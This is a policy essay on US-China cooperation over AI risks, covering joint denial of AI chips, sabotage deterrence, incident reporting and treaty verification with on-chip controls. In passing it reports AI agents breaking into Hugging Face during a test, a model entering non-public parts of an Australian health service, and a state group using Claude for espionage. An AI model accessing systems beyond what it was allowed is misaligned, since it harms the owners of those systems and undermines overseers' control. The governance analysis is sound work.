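Chinese scholars are more specific. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, lists AI's potential to help terrorist organisations among the dangers that no country can deal with alone, and suggests that the two countries could come to see each other as "co-risk bearers". In the Brookings collection, Qi Haotian writes that preventing such harm is a matter of each country's own security, so neither does the other a favour by helping.

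Qi sets three conditions for cooperation. It should deal with particular dangers, such as AI-enabled attacks on hospitals or banks. It should proceed in small, separate steps, such as both countries adopting safeguards on what models reveal about chemistry and biology. It should also leave countries free to use AI for development. Qi also argues that the worst risks arise when AI combines with other conditions. For example, an AI tool for designing organisms is most dangerous where laboratories are badly supervised, materials cross borders easily and people share practical know-how online. Governments could therefore reduce the danger without controlling the AI.

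The agreement among these scholars is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unconnected, because all of them have links to one research centre at Tsinghua University. The centre published Xiao's and Sun's essays, and Qi's came out of the unofficial dialogue it has run with Brookings since 2019. People who join such dialogues usually favour cooperation already. Xiao also admits that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the official talks. A Chinese negotiator could plausibly support the scholars' proposals, but they do not show what the government has decided to ask for.

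### Exclusion and open-weight models

Qi opposes "technological exclusion" and wants cooperation to help other countries build their capacity to manage AI. Many developing countries face AI-enabled fraud and disinformation without the regulators or police to deal with them. Qi fears that restrictive rules would also make it harder for these countries to catch up, and prefers better institutions and technical safeguards to "broad limitations on capability diffusion." A chip register needn't exclude anyone, but it would require a company in Kenya or Indonesia to satisfy officials in Washington or Beijing before buying chips.

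Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings collection, comes closer to supporting joint denial. Zheng wants the two countries to limit non-state actors' access to the most dangerous AI capabilities and to "enabling inputs", which could include chips. But Zheng also advises against "comprehensive technology denial regimes" and doubts that limits on quantities or materials would work for AI, which is cheap, widely sold and easy to copy.

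Zheng argues that nuclear weapons have been kept from terrorists because governments controlled the materials, took responsibility for companies and people on their territory, and agreed that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng's proposals for AI include versions of the last two, such as clearer duties for governments under the United Nations, but rely much less on controlling materials. A Chinese ban on selling chips to named terrorist groups could fit within these proposals, though a system that tracked every chip from sale to disposal would be harder to fit.

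China also promotes open-weight models abroad. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of leaving it to a few American companies. Sun makes a similar case for sharing open-source technology and basic algorithms. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also have a commercial motive, because they want cheap open models to be widely adopted.

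Open models can also be useful for security. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roytburg reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council that safeguards in closed American models had blocked his staff from using them for defence. They used an open Chinese model instead. Defenders benefit from a model that doesn't refuse requests about hacking, but attackers could too.

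In September Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the United States needed to develop more open-source models to counter China's. Washington isn't pressing China on safety grounds to stop publishing them. The two governments are thus competing to supply the kind of model that offers terrorists the easiest way around chip denial. If one government restricted its companies, the other country's companies would probably gain users.

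Joining Washington in denying chips to others could also strain China's relations with friendly countries. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Sun is careful to say that cooperation between the two powers is not meant to create a "G2" that runs AI for everyone else. Countries without nuclear weapons made a similar complaint about the superpowers in the 1960s. Beijing could refuse to supply terrorists without offending its partners, but refusing a friendly government would be much more awkward.

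### Chip denial and sabotage in Chinese writing

None of these four scholars proposes that China withhold AI chips from other countries, and none mentions MAIM. Neither idea appears in the AI passages of China's published accounts of the September summit. Xi reportedly gave Trump advice that was almost the opposite of MAIM, saying the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other." A host and guest would be expected to talk like this, so the remark is weak evidence of what the Chinese armed forces are planning.

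Zheng and Sun call for red lines on AI, by which they mean uses that both countries would renounce. Their model is the understanding Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024 that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, a redline is instead a warning to a rival about how far its research can go before someone attacks it.

One of Xiao's proposals would be hard to reconcile with MAIM. Xiao suggests that the two governments identify kinds of critical infrastructure that deserve protection and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. If the protected infrastructure included data centres, each government would be promising not to carry out the attacks that MAIM requires it to threaten. Leaving data centres out would look like a warning that they might be attacked.

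Xiao also worries that a government might take a technical failure for an attack and retaliate before it had time to check, a mistake that MAIM would make more likely. Sun would probably doubt the inspections that MAIM's supporters want. Sun writes that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are so sensitive that the two countries will struggle to be open about them in the near term.

The four scholars' silence on MAIM is weak evidence of what China thinks about it, because they were writing in English, largely for foreign readers, and Chinese strategists may discuss sabotage in Chinese or in secret. But MAIM is more stable when each side knows what the other would attack, and an American official could not learn from these essays which AI projects China would find intolerable.

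### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Before 2026, officials from the two countries had held one formal dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Zheng says it produced nothing substantive, partly because the two sides saw the threats differently. The table separates what both governments put in writing during 2026 from weaker evidence.

| Occasion | Both governments published | One side reported | One side proposed or expected |
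|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing summit, May | A general aim of "strategic stability" | US: the two sides were discussing AI guardrails | A protocol on non-state actors |
| New York talks, 20 September | No AI measure | US: the talks excluded chip export controls | US: mutual alerts about serious AI incidents |
| Washington summit, 24–25 September | An AI dialogue, a further exchange and an incident channel | China: the two countries can jointly prevent misuse | |
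| Bessent's speech, 10 November | No new measure | US: the dialogue is meant to guard against shared risks | US: exchange of methods for testing models |
| Shenzhen summit, 19 November | No specific AI measure | US: humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | China: an action plan for the whole relationship |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit records that the presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xiao says they also agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries were discussing safeguards for the most powerful models, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He thought the discussions would not be happening if China were ahead, and he expected the United States to write its practices and values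 into the rules and then "roll those out to the world."

Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators gave the opposite explanation, saying Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Each side was telling its own public that the other wanted talks out of weakness, which makes concessions harder to explain.

Reports from the Beijing summit also mentioned a planned protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. It would have applied joint denial to models instead of chips. The AI passages of the statements the two governments published in September do not include the protocol.

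Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China's account of the meeting mentioned AI but not this proposal. Four days after the meeting, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular economic and trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The officials in charge were therefore trade negotiators, which may have made it easier to start talking but left them poorly placed to settle questions about terrorism or sabotage.

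By the end of that week the proposal had become an agreement. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Washington summit and a statement from China's State Council announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, another exchange and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but the Trump administration uses that phrase for AI in general, so the talks are not limited to superintelligence. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) placed it in November.

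Both governments published an agreement to exchange views and communicate about incidents. Only the Chinese summary reports that Xi spoke of preventing misuse together, and it also reports that Trump supported closer cooperation on AI. Stan notes that the White House had not released its own account of the meeting by the next morning. Hours before he met Xi, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the Justice Department, so he probably did not think he had promised much.

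### Did the November session take place?

Speaking in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. Shi and Liu (2026) report in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* that he said the countries were still establishing the dialogue. At the same event, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, argued that cooperation could not solve every problem but none could be solved without it, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

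A week later, neither government had announced a separate date for the November exchange. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that China's public summary had not listed the work Bessent expected. Washington had announced its rule on remote access to chips three days before Trump was due to meet Xi again. Xiao had advised against new technology restrictions at such a time.

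Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum safeguards, but Trump gave no details. On the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship.

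Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Beijing confirmed this, it would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons, but not to third parties.

There seems to be no public report of a separate dialogue session in November. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. Another summit was expected in December, at the G20 meeting in Miami. As far as public reports show, the two governments have held the dialogue once, as part of a trade negotiation.

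### A channel without a definition of an incident

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed to, but Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents would count or what one side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes could not find out who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

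Two cases from 2026 show why the definition matters. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and in June another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. The company said it found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Both were serious failures of an American company's control over its AI, but neither involved a Chinese target. Washington could reasonably argue that it owed Beijing no warning in either case, while Beijing could argue that it needed to know such systems were breaking into computers abroad.

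MAIM would discourage the most useful reports, those of a government losing control of an AI system. That government might want its rival's help, or at least want the rival not to mistake the system's actions for an attack. But its report would also reveal that it had a dangerous project, perhaps a more advanced one than the rival suspected. Suppose that reporting an accident brings 3 units of benefit but may also provoke sabotage that does 20 units of harm. The government gains by reporting only if the chance of provoking sabotage is below 15%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how even a modest fear of attack could prevent reports when they were most needed.

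A report about terrorists reveals much less. If China warned that a criminal group was using a particular model to attack power stations, Washington would learn little about China's own projects. The channel could therefore help with joint denial even under MAIM if the governments agreed that misuse by third parties counts as an incident. Neither has said that it does. Stanciuc cites a Japanese newspaper report that American officials planned to raise AI-enabled cyberattacks in September and to ask AI companies on both sides to share information about threats. The September statements contain no agreement to share such information.

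### Leaving chips out of the talks

Greer said the New York talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. This was the subject China had most consistently wanted to reopen, and Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests at the September summit. So the exclusion disappointed Beijing rather than sparing it embarrassment.

Leaving chips off the agenda probably helped the two governments agree on the incident channel, which they announced jointly less than a week after the US proposed it. The US was not ready to give up its chip controls, and China would have had little interest in discussing them without some prospect of relief. But both presidents wanted results to announce, and they might have agreed on the channel even if chips had been discussed.

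But when the two governments set aside American restrictions on China in September 2026, they also left out the subject of joint denial, because they opened no separate discussion of keeping AI chips from third parties. During the Cold War, Moscow could discuss nuclear exports without accepting the Western embargo against it, because the two subjects had separate meetings.

Whether that was wise depends on how likely it was that including chips would make the talks collapse. Suppose that an incident channel is worth 2 to each government, and an agreement to deny chips to rogue actors is worth another 3. Each government gets 2 if they leave chips out, or 5 if they include chips and the talks succeed, but nothing if the talks collapse. Including chips is worthwhile only if the chance of collapse is below 60%, or below 33% if joint denial is worth only 1. This assumes that failure to agree on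 chips would end the talks entirely, but governments can often drop a difficult subject and keep the rest.

Talks that exclude chips can still cover model safeguards and the security of model weights, which matter most against small groups. But such talks leave out chip denial, the strongest tool for restraining a government like North Korea's.

### Would China keep its side of an agreement?

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that any agreement with China on AI would hurt the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, published the paper in July. Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing wants arms control for two reasons. The first is that it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies obey the rules while the Communist Party would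 let Chinese companies ignore them. The second is that China is behind in important areas, so it benefits if everyone else slows down. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor compliance with arms control.

They also consider verification almost impossible. The same AI model can write a legal brief, a fraudulent email and part of a protein design, with no visible change for an inspector to find. Computing time, model weights and engineers' skills are just as hard to count. They want the United States to act unilaterally to deny AI technology to China and its friends, and to press American allies to help.

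The strongest part of this case is the difference between the two legal systems. If an American company broke a rule on selling chips, a journalist, a rival or a court might expose it. A Chinese company that did the same with official approval would face far less risk at home. Dodge and Hochberg also cite an incident that suggests Beijing doesn't count its own operations as the misuse it wants to prevent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to carry out 80% to 90% of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets, and had breached roughly four of them.

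Their other claims are less convincing when applied to joint denial. Most of their examples concern states that broke limits on their own weapons, whereas joint denial would limit what China sells to others. Moscow, for instance, complied much better with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let it keep its nuclear weapons, than with the ban on biological weapons. China might well cheat on a cap on its own AI but still not want to arm terrorists.

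Their argument about verification is also hard to reconcile with their own recommendation. If nobody can inspect computing power, the United States can't enforce the strict export controls they want, which would cover even chips already in use abroad. They acknowledge that smugglers regularly get around the present controls. For large sales, American officials could look for evidence in the buyer's country instead of relying on access to China. Several thousand chips in North Korea would need a data centre and a lot of electricity, which satellites or spies might detect. A dozen or so chips would be much easier to hide, whether or not China had signed an agreement.

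Some evidence also weighs against the claim that Beijing wants everyone else to slow down. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", ABC News reports. But Amodei's essay also recommended keeping American chip controls on China, so the ministry may have objected to that more than to the slowdown.

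Those who expect cooperation rely on China's self-interest rather than its honesty. In the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan argues that both countries want to protect their own infrastructure and public from AI-enabled attacks. He notes that they have already cooperated to a limited degree against terrorism, cybercrime and drug trafficking. Zheng also expects cooperation, because neither power would have to restrain its own AI development. On this view, China would have reason to close a terrorist's account with a Chinese AI company even without much trust in Washington, because the next attack could be on a Chinese bank.

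Even sympathetic observers expect this to produce only small steps soon. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said after the September summit that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for competition, which made "aggressive action together" very difficult. A government can sincerely want to stop terrorists and still be unwilling to pay for inspections, offend its partners or give up profitable sales.

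Self-interest is also a better guide to how China would treat a terrorist group than to how it would treat a friendly government. China voted for the main UN sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, yet UN experts repeatedly reported illicit North Korean coal and oil transfers in Chinese waters, and in 2022 China joined Russia in vetoing new sanctions. Dodge and Hochberg could fairly expect China to treat a promise to keep AI chips out of North Korea the same way. China would have more reason to keep such a promise if it feared what North Korea would do with the chips, but none of the official statements from 2026 suggests that it does.

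## What form could joint denial take between rivals?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has published a plan for joint denial, but researchers have described several arrangements that could serve the purpose. They range in strictness from a series of meetings between technical experts to a treaty giving foreign inspectors continuous access to every sizeable AI data centre.

| Arrangement | What each power reveals | Who checks | Penalty for violations | Sabotage threats |
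|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange | Its methods for testing models and making them safer | Nobody | None, since nobody promises anything | Continue |
| Parallel chip tracking | That it keeps a register, and which buyers it refuses | Each government checks its own companies | None, though the other power may stop too | Continue |
| Common safeguards on models | Test results and details of suspected misuse | Each power tests the other's models where it can | Loss of shared information, or a ban on the model | Continue, and discourage sharing |
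| Secure Chips Agreement | Who owns its chips and how large data centres use them | An international agency | Loss of chip imports | Not part of the plan |
| Treaty against superintelligence | The site of every sizeable cluster, and the code and data for larger training runs | A joint technical body and both powers' spies | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | Written into the treaty |

Stricter arrangements would do much more to stop a pariah state from collecting thousands of chips, but would add little protection against a terrorist cell.

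### Meetings and separate registers

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes regular meetings between technical experts from the two governments. They would compare how they test whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, or make errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The governments would not trade concessions. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested a crisis mechanism with agreed limits on model theft and use by non-state actors, but MacCarthy and Schonander think even that is too ambitious for now.

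Neither side can cheat, because neither promises anything. The meetings could still fail, as the Geneva talks of 2024 did. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Each side might also hold back its best tests, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains clues about how to make one. An exchange might help a developer notice a dangerous skill before publishing a model, but the developer wouldn't have to act on it.

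Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls for "parallel" action, in which each government takes precautions because it sees the need for them itself. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the example of the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, in which neither president's restraint depended on the other's. They apply the idea to testing models, but it would suit chips too. Each government would track its own chips with the licences, inspections and location checks described earlier, and refuse to supply terrorist groups. Neither government would share its records, because they could give its rival a list of targets.

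Separate registers give neither power any evidence that the other's register works. This hardly matters when the chips are being denied to terrorists, because in the earlier game each power needed only 2% confidence that the other would withhold them. For a pariah state, each power needed at least 40%. Smuggling cases could supply some evidence. If American investigators found a Huawei chip in a smuggler's warehouse, they could ask Beijing who the chip's last registered owner was. A prompt and accurate answer would show that China kept good records while revealing only one entry.

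### Common safeguards on models

The two powers could also agree on what no published model should be able to do. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a contest essay by Charlie Andrade, an undergraduate at the University of Kansas, suggests three limits. No AI system should improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks on its own. Government bodies in both countries would define these limits together, and developers would test each leading model against them before release. Andrade thinks this is practical because only about two dozen organisations work at the frontier.

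Each power could check the other's open-weight models by downloading them, running the tests itself and trying to fine-tune away their refusals, as a terrorist might. These checks require no trust, but they happen only after publication, too late to prevent the harm. They would also favour the United States, since Chinese companies publish many of their best models and the leading American companies mostly do not. In July 2026 the American government was still restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users.

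*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes testing closed models inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. This would hide the model's weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer. Simple versions may be available soon, though present chips might not withstand attacks by a determined state. The tests are also immature, and a dangerous model can pass one.

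Alongside the tests, the governments could share information about people who try to misuse models, but not about software flaws that each hopes to use against the other.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would allow large sales of advanced chips only to countries whose AI rules met the standards of a new International AI Agency.

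He would build the system in four phases. First, every advanced chip would get a unique identity and an entry in a register, which could start with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Members would then make the last recorded holder responsible for any missing chip and carry out random audits. Later chips would contain security features, perhaps including one that blocked large training runs until several parties had signed their approval. Finally, members would withhold chips from countries that did not comply.

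Since chips soon go out of date, a country that lost its supply would quickly feel the effects, and it could regain the supply by correcting the fault. Belfield also wants the agency to help members use AI, as the IAEA promotes civilian nuclear power. He expects this to take years or decades. The IAEA, founded in 1957, did not settle on its model for full inspections until the early 1970s.

Under Belfield's proposal as drafted, the United States and its allies would deny the chips. Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over chip controls, and fear of espionage. China could regain access to chips by proving that it meets the standards. But unlike the Soviet Union, which helped write the nuclear rules, China would be applying to a body run by American allies.

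China could instead join as a supplier with an equal say over the rules. The main penalty, cutting off chip imports, would then be much weaker, since a country that makes its own chips can survive without imports. Washington could threaten to resume its own sales to a pariah state if China cheated, but that would harm both powers.

The agreement would also do little about small groups. Belfield argues that random audits would be enough because a frontier training run needs so many chips, and he wants to leave small amounts of computing power alone.

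### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would put the United States and China in charge of a much stricter system. They would be the first two members of its Executive Council, and each would have a veto. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The illustrative frontier run described earlier would use 180 times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could examine the code and data.

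Members would have 120 days to declare every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and place it in a monitored facility. They would list the chips' locations and serial numbers, update the list every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The treaty's technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing.

Punishment would begin with extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of AI hardware. As a last resort, a member could take "Protective Actions" against a dangerous project, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. That member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The treaty would therefore make the sabotage that MAIM relies on a legal means of enforcement.

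The two powers would still have trouble enforcing the rules against each other. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's unanimous approval, so either China or the United States could block one on its own territory. Either could also veto a finding that it had broken the treaty. The accuser would then have to rely on its own spies and decide alone whether to attack. It would have much better information than under MAIM, but the final decision would be just as dangerous.

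Even this treaty would not cover the terrorist cell's 16 chips if they were no more powerful than H100s. The drafters chose the limit partly because smaller groups of chips are hard to find. They think governments could easily locate a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They also accept that nobody could stop people from using open-weight models already in circulation, though the treaty would ban large modifications to them.

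The treaty requires far more than joint denial does. Two governments that accepted its limits on training would already have given up the race that MAIM is meant to restrain.

### What inspectors can check

Inspectors could start counting declared chips immediately, using visits and security cameras, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared job and compare the results, but they would need a computer that both governments trusted not to leak secrets.

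According to the study, limits on the connections between chips are more promising. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but a very slow link to the outside. It could still send text to users, but it couldn't exchange data quickly enough to join other groups in a large training run. Most of the methods the study reviews would need years of development.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sorts verification methods into six layers, some on the chip, some around it and some involving staff. They include network taps, analogue sensors and whistleblower programmes. A government might evade one of these, but it would struggle to keep sensor readings, network records and engineers' accounts all consistent with a false story.

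Research is harder to police than large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines 28 possible ways to verify limits on it, several of which aren't ready. He cites a study of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. He also expects AI systems to do much of the research. They are easier to copy and hide than human researchers, but monitoring them intrusively would raise fewer legal and moral objections.

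These difficulties matter much less for joint denial than for a ban on superintelligence. To keep chips from North Korea, Washington and Beijing need to know where chips go after they leave the factory, but not what each other's chips are computing. They could therefore do without the most intrusive and least developed methods.

### Chips that can prove what they have done

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie describe a way to check a chip's work without exposing it. A small security processor would sit beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disabled the device if anyone tampered with it. If an owner had promised not to train a model above a certain size, the processor would measure the work, or compare the chip's memory with the job the owner had declared, and then sign a statement that the owner had kept the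 promise. A foreign inspector could check the signature without seeing the data, the model or the code.

The processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking large training runs or running only approved models. But it couldn't detect malicious intent, because a criminal looking for flaws in somebody else's software may ask a model to do exactly the same work as a company checking its own.

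Both powers would have to believe that the processor had no secret weakness. People have long suspected the NSA of weakening two American encryption standards, and a Chinese engineer would expect the same here. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides review an open-source design together, or create a new one and justify every choice to each other. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie suggest that using two processors might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

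Two processors would prevent either country from faking a report alone. But if any disagreement between the processors locked the device, either country could sabotage it by designing its own processor to disagree on command.

The powers would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose inspectors on site, independent tests, and random allocation of finished chips so that a saboteur couldn't choose who received the altered ones. Experts would closely examine about one chip in 1,000. They would have a 63% chance of finding at least one altered chip if there were 1,000 of them, but only about a 10% chance if there were 100. The checks would therefore be more likely to expose preparations for a large secret training run, which would need many altered chips, than a plan to steal a copy of a powerful model, which might need only one.

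Nobody has yet produced on-chip controls that rival powers could rely on. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one type in under two years, then add it to existing chips. A year later, the superintelligence treaty proposal reported no known significant progress on such controls and estimated that they would take another two to five years. Until they are ready, governments would have to depend on site visits and registries of chips.

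If the technology matures, it could offer a gentler form of MAIM. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each bloc the power to disable much of the other's AI hardware by refusing to renew its operating permits. A country falling behind could use this power to bargain for a slowdown or a share of the AI technology, without threatening missile strikes. Neither government seems likely to accept this arrangement while the two remain at odds over Taiwan.

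### How much trust each arrangement needs

Technical exchanges, separate registers aimed at terrorists, and tests of published models need no trust between the rivals, because neither side gives up anything the other could exploit. Shared warnings need a little trust, since a tip might be false, but investigators can usually check an account or a shipment before acting on the tip.

Joint denial of chips to a pariah state depends on trust unless each power can verify that the other is refusing sales. Inspectors could verify much of this for large sales. The superintelligence treaty also replaces trust with inspection, but missing a violation would do far more harm. Two powers could recover if inspectors missed one shipment to a smuggler, but perhaps not if they missed a secret project that gave its owner lasting dominance.

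Aarne and Petrie calculate when two rivals would keep to a broad agreement on AI safety. They assume that each values winning the race 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, and that the first to break the agreement would have at most a 75% chance of winning. In that case, even a 10% chance that a renewed race would end in catastrophe could be enough to keep both rivals in the agreement.

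The margin is narrow in a simple version of the sum. If the present balance is worth 1 and losing the race is worth 0, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.13, without any catastrophe. A 10% chance of a catastrophe no worse than losing reduces that to 1.01, which is still slightly better than keeping the agreement. If the catastrophe counts as −1, breaking the agreement is worth only 0.91. The agreement therefore depends on leaders believing that a catastrophe would be worse than losing.

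Aarne and Petrie also expect an agreement to be more stable if chips only report violations than if they enforce the rules. With chips that only report, China could respond at once if it found the United States cheating, because its own chips could still do any work. With chips that enforce the rules, China's might stay locked while American engineers who had secretly found a way around the restrictions moved ahead.

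### The countries left out

Every arrangement that restricts chip sales needs a way to decide who is rogue. The two powers could name the rogue actors in a list, but they would disagree about several governments friendly to Beijing. Belfield would have the agency judge each country's conduct against published standards. The superintelligence treaty would deny chips to any country that did not join, and would treat unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

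A test of conduct is fairer than a list, but a pariah state might pass it. North Korea once belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then left and built a bomb. To guard against this, the superintelligence treaty requires a departing member to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its larger groups of chips, but it is unclear who would make a nuclear-armed government comply.

Under Belfield's plan, countries that accepted the rules would get chips and help with using AI. The superintelligence treaty would offer them monitored chips of their own, and would not automatically stop outsiders from renting chips in member countries. Neither plan gives small countries much power. The treaty's Council could invite some of them to join its debates, but Washington and Beijing would make the decisions. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could form a bloc with a shared vote on any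 change to the rules enforced by chips.

Critics have long complained that the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfairly divides the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. Belfield expects the same complaint about chips, perhaps from large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The complaint is stronger against joint denial alone than against the superintelligence treaty, which would at least limit American and Chinese training. Under joint denial, the two leading AI powers would keep racing each other while deciding who else could buy the hardware. They would also be the main sellers, so they could use safety rules to reward friends and hold back competitors.

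Belfield answers that American export controls already affect the whole market, and that his agreement would give excluded countries a way to regain access. This won't persuade a government that thinks the United States had no right to impose the controls. A better reply is that countries with weak cyber defences and health systems have the most to lose from AI-enabled attacks, so they gain from denial even if they never build a leading model. Many countries gave up nuclear weapons for a similar reason, to avoid having nuclear-armed neighbours.

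That reply is convincing only if honest buyers can get chips. The two powers would need to publish their criteria, guarantee chips to any country that met them, and let a refused buyer appeal to someone other than its competitors. They would also have to record their own exports under the same rules. If they refused these terms, the excluded countries would be right to suspect a cartel, and some would look for a supplier outside it.
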